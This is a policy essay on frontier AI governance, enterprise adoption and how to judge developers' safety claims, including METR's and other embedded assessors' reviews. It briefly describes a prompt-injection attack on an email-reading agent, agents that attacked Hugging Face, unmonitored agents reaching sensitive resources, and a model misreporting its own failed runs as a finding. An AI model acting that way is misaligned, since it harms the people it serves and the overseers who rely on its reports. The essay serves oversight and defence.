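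OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would also make CAISI the main federal body for AI safety and base national rules on what the states have already agreed. California, New York and Illinois have all advanced laws on frontier models. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls this approach "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Anthropic argues in its framework that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

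### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had made by December 4. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. The government could also require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but open-weight models catch up with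 the leading models in hacking within about seven months.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The table compares it with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Government's power over a release | State laws |
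|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Several options, including fines and bans, possibly only through a court | Remain unless federal rules are at least as strong as its toughest measures |
| OpenAI's proposals (June) | Mandatory tests but no veto | Serve as the basis for national rules |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Can block a model by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some |
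| FRONTIER Act | Can block dangerous models | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act | Must approve advanced models first | Stronger ones remain |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Can block models and limit how fast abilities grow | Stronger ones remain |

The critics were right about the test of imminent risk. A model that helps people design a pathogen could be dangerous for years before anyone could prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft also let evaluators work without a licence, although Anthropic had suggested in June that the government look into licensing them. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Imprecise wording may be the whole explanation, but lawmakers shouldn't assume that a company's draft bill will be as strict as its published principles.

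### Voluntary promises at home and abroad

While Congress debates, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, have made promises to the White House in an accord they signed on September 29, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the month. They must put minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December auditing requirement just by signing a contract.

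The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is wider but vaguer. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9 together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

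The alerts could be the most useful part. Most countries have no testing institute and no leading AI company, so they often learn about a new danger from the news. A health ministry that heard about a flaw at the same time as the American government could warn its hospitals before attackers used it. The signatories still need to agree on what counts as serious and how quickly to tell one another.

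### Depending on the companies

Governments rely on AI companies for information about AI products, but the same companies sell them those products and want light regulation. California, which regulates frontier developers, gets a 50% discount on Claude for its agencies and local governments, according to a headline carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The discount gives the state a reason to want good relations with Anthropic, a company it regulates, though it doesn't show that California has been lenient.

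Some of this help makes governments more dependent on AI companies. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised the American government computing power for testing and teams of staff to work on the government's priorities. CAISI, with about 30 people, probably needs both. But testers who rely on a company's computers and engineers will find it harder to criticise that company. The government also depended on a company for the warning about Fable, a jailbreak report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells AI services.

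Governments can also pressure AI companies. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and that open hostility could have interfered with its plans to sell shares. A company in that position may hesitate to tell officials that one of their AI plans is dangerous.

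The most useful remedy would be a testing body with its own specialists and computers, legal duties, and the right to examine models without an invitation. It should publish its conclusions even if it must withhold the details. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for relying on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. Putting government evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would give them information that companies don't volunteer, though the evaluators would need to rotate to avoid growing too close to the people they inspect.

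Private evaluators can add to this if a common fund pays them and companies don't choose their own evaluators. Anthropic suggests both. Governments can also keep the officials who buy AI separate from those who test it, and require tools that work with several companies' models. None of this is expensive by the industry's standards. Matching AISI's budget would give CAISI about $80 million a year, less than a tenth of the $1 billion in Daybreak credits that OpenAI has promised to utilities, local governments and other defenders.

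## Helping companies adapt

Companies depend on AI developers much as governments do, and most have no specialists who can test a model. For example, a firm that services hospital scanners might want AI to prepare its repair quotes. It would have to choose which tasks to give the model, check the results, limit what its AI agents can access, secure its own systems, and decide what happens to the staff who used to write the quotes. A developer can help but can't do this work for the firm.

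| Task | What the developer can supply | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Test results and known weaknesses | Try the model on its own work |
| Checking results | Notice before a model or its safeguards change | Decide what counts as correct, and test again after each change |
| Limiting agents | Details of attacks that worked in the developer's tests, and records of what an agent did | Set permissions, require approvals and keep its own logs |
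| Securing systems | Models that are good at finding flaws | Install patches, keep backups and replace old equipment |
| Changing jobs | Data on how customers use AI | Decide whom to retrain, move or lay off |

### Why published scores aren't enough

Developers publish many test results, but a buyer can't tell from them how well a model will do a particular job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. From this, the scanner firm can tell that the model is fairly slow and sometimes fails, but not whether it can understand an engineer's fault notes.

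Broader tests have the same limitation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built OpenAI's test, *GDPval*, from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) test only the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, so they deliberately leave out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in their November results, but they call it bad at software engineering, so a company that used the overall ranking to choose a model for programming would have chosen badly.

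Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of one another. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

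Some mistakes were much harder to spot than others. Anyone could see at a glance that Fable 5.1 had crammed too much information into a chart. Astra set such a low limit on answer length in a pilot experiment that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and someone who read only the conclusions would have believed it.

In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of general ability. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so a company that would otherwise hire a contractor might reasonably accept their work. The models also preferred their own output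 to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model grade its own work.

The "none on any task" result makes the models look less useful than they are, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch's work is also unusually open-ended, and the models did better on clearly defined jobs. The scanner firm could therefore get much better results than Epoch, or worse ones, and it can find out only by running its own test. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test to see how fast it improves.

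### A test with the checking included

Suppose the scanner firm has Fable 5.2 write 100 old repair quotes again. The model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. All the other figures here are invented. An employee takes an hour to write each quote, which costs $60. The model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 per quote, and an employee then spends 20 minutes checking each draft.

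An expert who knows what each repair needed grades both sets of quotes. The model got 70 quotes right and 30 wrong. The employee caught 27 of the wrong ones and spent 40 minutes fixing each, but missed three. One of the original quotes was wrong. A wrong quote costs $1,000 because an engineer arrives at the hospital with the wrong part.

| Cost per 100 quotes | Staff alone | Model, checked by staff |
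|---|---|---|
| Writing | $6,000 | $120 |
| Checking | None | $2,000 |
| Fixing the errors found | None | $1,080 |
| Errors that reach a hospital | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,000 | $6,200 |

The firm would save 11% in total, compared with 98% on the writing alone. The total saving would disappear if each wrong quote cost $1,400 instead of $1,000. The difference between one missed error and three could easily be due to chance, so the firm should keep counting errors after it starts using the model.

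The model accounts for only about 2% of the total cost. Similarly, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time. For work like this, the firm should choose the model whose mistakes are rarest and easiest to see, even if it costs twice as much. The model's price matters more for work that nobody needs to check. Kan and colleagues think Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and Mowshowitz finds it no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

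Testing also costs money. Redoing the old quotes costs $3,200, and grading the 200 results adds $3,000 if the expert needs 15 minutes for each. At a saving of $8 a quote, the firm recovers the $6,200 after 775 quotes, which takes nearly eight months if it writes 100 a month. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November, so a small firm can't repeat the full test for every version. It could keep 20 difficult cases and run those after each change, including changes to the safeguards. When Fable 5 returned in July, for instance, it was the same model but blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

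Developers could make it easier for companies to adapt by announcing model changes in advance, keeping the old version available for a while, and publishing the kinds of mistakes they know their models make. They could do all of this without sending staff to the customer.

### What AI agents may touch

An agent that reads email is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. Someone posing as a customer could send the scanner firm a fault report containing an instruction to reply with the firm's confidential price list. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) notes that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, such attacks succeeded more often when the model was acting as an agent.

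A developer can train its model to resist these attacks, but the firm using it decides how much damage a successful attack can do. For example, if an agent can read fault reports and save drafts but can't send email, it can't email company data to an attacker, and an employee can spot the odd draft. The agent should have its own account, so that the firm can see what it did and shut it off without locking out an employee. A person should approve anything that is hard to undo, such as a payment. These limits make the agent less convenient, and staff will be tempted to relax them once the agent has worked well for a few months.

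Even developers get this wrong, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Investigators in that case needed records from both companies, so a customer should keep its own logs of what its agents do, especially if it has asked the developer not to store its data.

Companies can also buy protection from security firms that use OpenAI's hacking models on clients' behalf. Through OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, security firms can build a model into a product that gives customers only some of the model's functions. Either way, the customer doesn't have to pass OpenAI's vetting. OpenAI counted more than 35 such products and services in September.

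Several of them guard against risks from customers' own AI. Abnormal looks for unusual behaviour by accounts, including those that AI agents use. Tenable inspects agents, and the connectors that link them to other software, before a customer installs either. Cisco was still validating OpenAI's models for a similar scanner.

OpenAI's list describes what each product is for but includes no prices or detection rates. Mboizi quotes a Zscaler executive praising Daybreak, but Zscaler is one of the partners selling through the network. He advises buyers to ask what data a tool can reach, where a person has to approve its actions, and how they will verify its findings independently. Independent verification is difficult for a firm that is buying the service because it has no experts. Such a firm could choose a service that cites the evidence behind each verdict, as Sophos promises to do, and occasionally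 pay an outsider to check a few.

OpenAI has also published the design of its Defense Factory, a system in which agents continuously look for flaws and prepare tested fixes for people to review. A company needs engineers to build a similar system, so the scanner firm would benefit mainly if its software suppliers built one.

### Engineers placed with customers

Developers also send engineers, known as forward deployed engineers, to work inside customers' organisations. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) traces the role to the data company Palantir and describes it as a mix of software, sales and platform engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were hiring for the role by June 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026).

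OpenAI set up a separate business for this work in May, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from investors. In a typical project, according to its announcement (OpenAI, 2026), engineers look for the places where AI would be most valuable, choose a few processes with the customer's managers and staff, and then build systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and tools. The company started with about 150 engineers and specialists from the firm Tomoro. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that buying a second firm, Northslope, brought the number of engineers into the hundreds.

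Anthropic has a smaller equivalent called Ode, formed with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 engineers within a $1.5 billion joint venture, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Parekh (2026), *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*. Microsoft set up its own version before OpenAI did, according to 赵's Chinese article *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, which also draws on the *Journal*.

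This help reaches very few companies. OpenAI says more than a million businesses use its products, and a project takes one to five engineers for months or years. Several hundred engineers can therefore serve only a few hundred customers at a time. 赵 reports that the Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers after the Northslope deal and would favour those with long relationships with OpenAI, so a regional hospital is unlikely to be among the first. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include prices.

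Other companies will mostly have to go through consultants. OpenAI is spending $150 million on a network of partners that includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reports that IBM's consulting arm will include engineers trained by OpenAI.

The Spanish bank BBVA reports that its staff had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which some agents check the work of others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, a large improvement that the bank's staff credit to the engineer. But BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, nobody outside has checked the figure, and the tool is still wrong one time in five. Wider surveys reveal little about whether such projects benefit the companies that undertake them. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*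 lists a finding that one in five American workers now delegates tasks to AI that they would have given to other people. This shows that workers find AI useful, but not what their employers gain from it.

### Help or sales

Much of this is plainly sales. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* places the team partly in "go-to-market", which means sales and marketing. Its advertisement for a *Forward Deployed Engineer* says the engineers will measure their success by customers' use of the finished systems, measurable effects on customers' work, and feedback that changes OpenAI's product plans. Measuring the effects on customers' work is in the customer's interest, but an engineer who advised against using AI would do badly on the measure of use.

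Companies can still benefit from help that OpenAI sells them. OpenAI has good reason to build systems that work, because customers will eventually stop paying for ones that don't. The ownership of the Deployment Company is a bigger concern. Its investors include private equity firms and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain, which other companies pay for advice on what to buy. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. At one of those businesses, the owner and the consultant may both tell a manager that the company needs OpenAI's engineers, when both would profit from the contract.

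Depending on one supplier is risky too. During the June shutdown, customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. A scanner firm that had built its quotes around Fable would have needed another model or its old staff. A customer that can't switch also misses other suppliers' improvements. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter. For work that people have to check, quality matters more than price, and being stuck with the weaker model would be expensive when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks.

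A company buying help from an AI developer can ask the developer's engineers which tasks they would leave to people, and which they would give to a cheaper model or a competitor's. If they name none, they are promoting their product rather than giving advice. Before the project starts, the buyer should write the test for whether the system works, including the cost of checking its output, and make part of the payment depend on the result. It should also keep the test cases, instructions and logs when the engineers leave. Before the final payment, it can run the same cases through another developer's model to see how hard it would be to switch. The buyer can still switch if this takes an afternoon, but already depends on the first developer if it takes a month.

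### What happens to the staff

In the invented test, checking and fixing 100 quotes took about 51 hours instead of 100. The scanner firm could use the 49 hours saved to answer hospitals faster, or it could lay somebody off. Amodei says Anthropic always steers its customers towards the first kind of choice. That advice is good for society, but the customer decides, and layoffs are often the quicker way to save money.

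Anthropic's main contribution to the evidence is its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. The index can show that customers have begun to give Claude a kind of work, such as writing quotes, but not whether anyone lost a job because of it. It also covers only one developer's users. Amodei acknowledges that governments have data Anthropic doesn't, and wants them to expand their statistics to track job losses caused by AI.

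In June Anthropic also published a policy framework on job displacement and said it intended to commit substantial money to it, though Amodei doesn't say how much in his essay. He suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, grants for training, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If wage insurance covered half the loss, someone whose annual pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would receive $8,000. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he thinks governments would probably need to support many people's incomes long term, perhaps by taxing the companies concerned or capital gains. He accepts that such measures would make the economy less efficient, but expects productivity gains from AI to make up for it. Governments would have to enact and pay for nearly all of this.

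The OpenAI Foundation runs a separate programme called Jobs and Economic Futures, which aims to understand and shape what work will mean for future generations. Zaremba writes that the foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year, but he doesn't say how much of that will go to this programme. The programme may get none of the $25 billion that the foundation plans to invest in later years.

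Neither company has promised to measure what happens to staff at the customers where its engineers have worked. Those engineers are present while a customer reorganises its work. With the customer's permission, they could record how many people did the job before they arrived and how many did it a year after they left.

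## Judging whether a developer has done enough

Most figures developers publish about their work for society measure effort or intentions, such as flaws found, credits offered and partners signed up. An official, journalist or investor learns more by asking what a hospital or health service can do now that it couldn't do before. One way to measure a result would be to count a customer's staff a year after a developer's engineers leave.

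| Task | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Could the test have produced a worrying result? | Thresholds set in advance, a control group, a reviewer who saw the unpublished data | The developer loosens a threshold just as a model approaches it |
| Blocking | Do the safeguards cover every route to the model, and how many attackers get through? | Outside jailbreak tests, false-alarm rates for biologists and security staff, an audit that includes contractors | Some group of users turns out to have had no safeguards |
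| Access | Who got the stronger model, how soon, and who was refused? | Approvals, refusals and removals by type of user, and waiting times | Big customers wait days and hospitals wait months |
| Repair | How many confirmed flaws have users patched? | Patches released and installed, by severity | Flaws found rise much faster than flaws patched |
| Disease defences | What can a health service do now that it couldn't do last year? | Money paid out, equipment delivered, days from sample to warning in a drill | The developer repeats a pledge without naming recipients |
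| Incident response | How long did the developer take to notice, stop and disclose the incident? | A dated timeline that outsiders and victims have checked | Victims or journalists reveal it first |
| Help for institutions | Does the institution cope better, even without the developer? | Unannounced drills, results before and after, the cost of switching supplier | The only successes reported are users, credits or attendance |

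Developers tend to start by publishing whatever they can count earliest, which for software is the number of flaws found. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for fixing flaws that AI finds. The plan draws on experience with PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and lets maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. If OpenAI published how many flaws were at each stage and how long they had been there, anyone could see which stages delay repairs.

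The amount a developer promises can also be much larger than the amount that leads to useful work. Suppose a company promises $100 million in credits. Organisations claim $60 million and use $25 million before the credits expire, and $10 million of that pays for scans that lead to repairs. All four figures would be accurate, but the press release would give the $100 million. If each dollar of credit costs the company 30 cents to supply, the useful part cost it $3 million. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), in which Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each "expect to invest" at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate models. This is a forecast that nobody can check properly until the money is spent.

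Averaging the rows into one score would be a mistake. Generous grants for disease surveillance don't make up for leaving one route to the model without safeguards, because an attacker needs only one such route.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

System cards contain the most detail about testing, but the developer chooses the tests, writes up the results and wants to release the model. A card is most trustworthy when the developer set its threshold before the test or reports something embarrassing. Comparing successive cards often reveals more than reading one alone, as the changing thresholds in the biological tests showed.

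Risk reports cover more, including models that a company uses only internally. The reasons they give for their ratings matter more than the ratings themselves. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" although Anthropic's best tests could no longer measure improvement. The evidence for that rating had therefore become weaker.

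Admissions against a company's interest are the most credible parts of these reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, lists several from August, including that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that, in one instance, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Readers who mark Anthropic down for each admission but give a silent competitor the benefit of the doubt reward silence. The same report has a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of its own risk, which Anthropic may find useful but which isn't independent evidence.

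Employees know things that aren't written down, such as whether a safety team can delay a launch. Their testimony is strongest when it is specific and someone else can confirm it. "Staff saw an alert on this date and carried on" is much better evidence than "the culture is reckless". Jacob Coxon and the former Anthropic safety researcher who wrote about his departure mostly offered judgements about competition and risk. Those are worth hearing from people who were there, but they don't settle whether a particular safeguard works. Testimony may also be biased, since former employees may have grievances and current ones usually own shares. Silence proves little either, because staff may be under pressure not to speak. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company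 then dropped the requirement.

Legal disclosures are useful evidence because companies can be penalized for lying in them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document that American companies must give investors before selling shares to the public. But companies protect themselves by warning investors about everything that might go wrong, so a warning in an S-1 is little evidence of how likely the harm is. The spending, contracts and investigations disclosed there are more useful, because readers can compare these facts with the company's public claims. In a lawsuit, the complaint gives one side's allegations, and the documents and sworn answers that come out later are usually better evidence.

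### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can correct for a company's bias if they see what the public can't. METR's October 2026 review is a good test of this. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

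A rating of low risk that depends on a model's limited ability no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic has released two newer versions of Mythos since July. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the rating might have been "low" even if the risk was higher.

The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Examples that the company had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, which is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company read the withheld material.

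This was still a light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so they couldn't look for problems it had left out. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. It did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Even an unused veto matters, because reviewers know about it while they are writing.

METR's other reviews give some idea of how independent it is. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. According to METR, Anthropic had judged what its model could do mainly from a survey of 16 staff. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*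 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much deeper access for its November work than in October, so its verdict was better informed, but the public could check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from speeding up. METR could still say what kinds of evidence were missing and publish its main conclusions.

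Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of auditing is premature. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can check accounts against agreed rules, but METR mostly has to use its judgement, so an official should treat its verdict as informed expert opinion.

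Gyges (2026) is a harsher critic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR is too small, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the job. Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything. But concluding that METR therefore isn't a meaningful check goes too far, because METR has twice in 2026 publicly told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate.

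### Assessors inside the companies

The attack on Hugging Face gave both companies a reason to give assessors access earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover.

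Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | Staff and time | What it may see | Limits on publication |
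|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Versions of the model and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
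| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, including their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can redact, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The inner workings of models in training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

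*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) leads with the most important of Anthropic's terms, the lack of a veto. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September that it would match Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good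 Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme breaks Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule could keep staff testimony out of the reports. Suppose an engineer says that colleagues ignored a warning, and no log records it. OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Even that disclosure has some value, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

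OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but much less for a finding that staff skipped a test.

Payment affects independence too. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. METR relies mainly on donations and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive losing a company's goodwill. Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward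 fit for that standard, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and belongs to OpenAI's network of sales partners while it evaluates Anthropic.

Hardly any of this work concerns biological weapons or attacks on hospitals. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They may help prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but a health minister won't learn from them whether the biology classifiers work. SecureBio, which is also among Anthropic's evaluators, is better placed to assess that.

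### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models before release and protect their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company against a detailed rubric. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

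These scores measure what companies disclosed, which isn't always what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets a zero, and a company can score highly by publishing a good policy even if it ignores that policy. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't verify the promises than that companies broke them. It doesn't cover xAI or any Chinese developer, because none of them had signed.

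xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, both signed the commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta met that deadline, but xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August. None of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison comes from a Chinese company.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework, but they also made a harder promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make some commitments depend on its competitors is hard to reconcile with that promise, yet the company would pass a check for whether a framework exists both before and after the change. Google has had trouble with a simpler promise. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused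 it of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of the safety tests only weeks later.

### Safety ratings, and the companies with little evidence

The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its researchers collect evidence on several dozen indicators, and a panel of outside experts uses it to grade the developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D-.

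Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. For example, in answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI says that it worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs on outside testing, and that assessors got early versions of its o3 model. That shows who took part, but not how much time they had or whether their findings changed anything. The grades also favour companies that publish a lot, and the ranking depends partly on what the panel chose to count. They predate Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show an investor how the companies handled either.

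A gap between a C+ and a D is probably meaningful, because the companies differ greatly in what they test and disclose. The gap between Anthropic and Google is small enough that another panel might reverse their order.

Google and Meta have had at least one deeper outside assessment. Both took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies could start operating without permission. xAI and the Chinese developers didn't take part.

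Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release for download, and the American and British government institutes have done so. Those tests measure what a model can do and how easily it refuses, but not whether the company responds well to incidents, protects its unreleased models or helps hospitals repair their software. The answers to most of those questions are unknown for xAI and the Chinese developers. This doesn't mean the companies have failed, but a regulator has good reason to ask them for the missing evidence before trusting them.

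### Applying the table to Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme for repairing important software has produced more public evidence than most, so it makes a fair example. An answer is "shown" if outsiders have confirmed it or can check it in public records, and "claimed" if it depends on Anthropic's word. Disease defences don't apply to this programme.

| Task | What is known | Mark |
|---|---|---|
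| Testing | Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws | Shown |
| Blocking | Partners agreed to use the model only for cybersecurity, but there is no outside check that they all did | Unknown |
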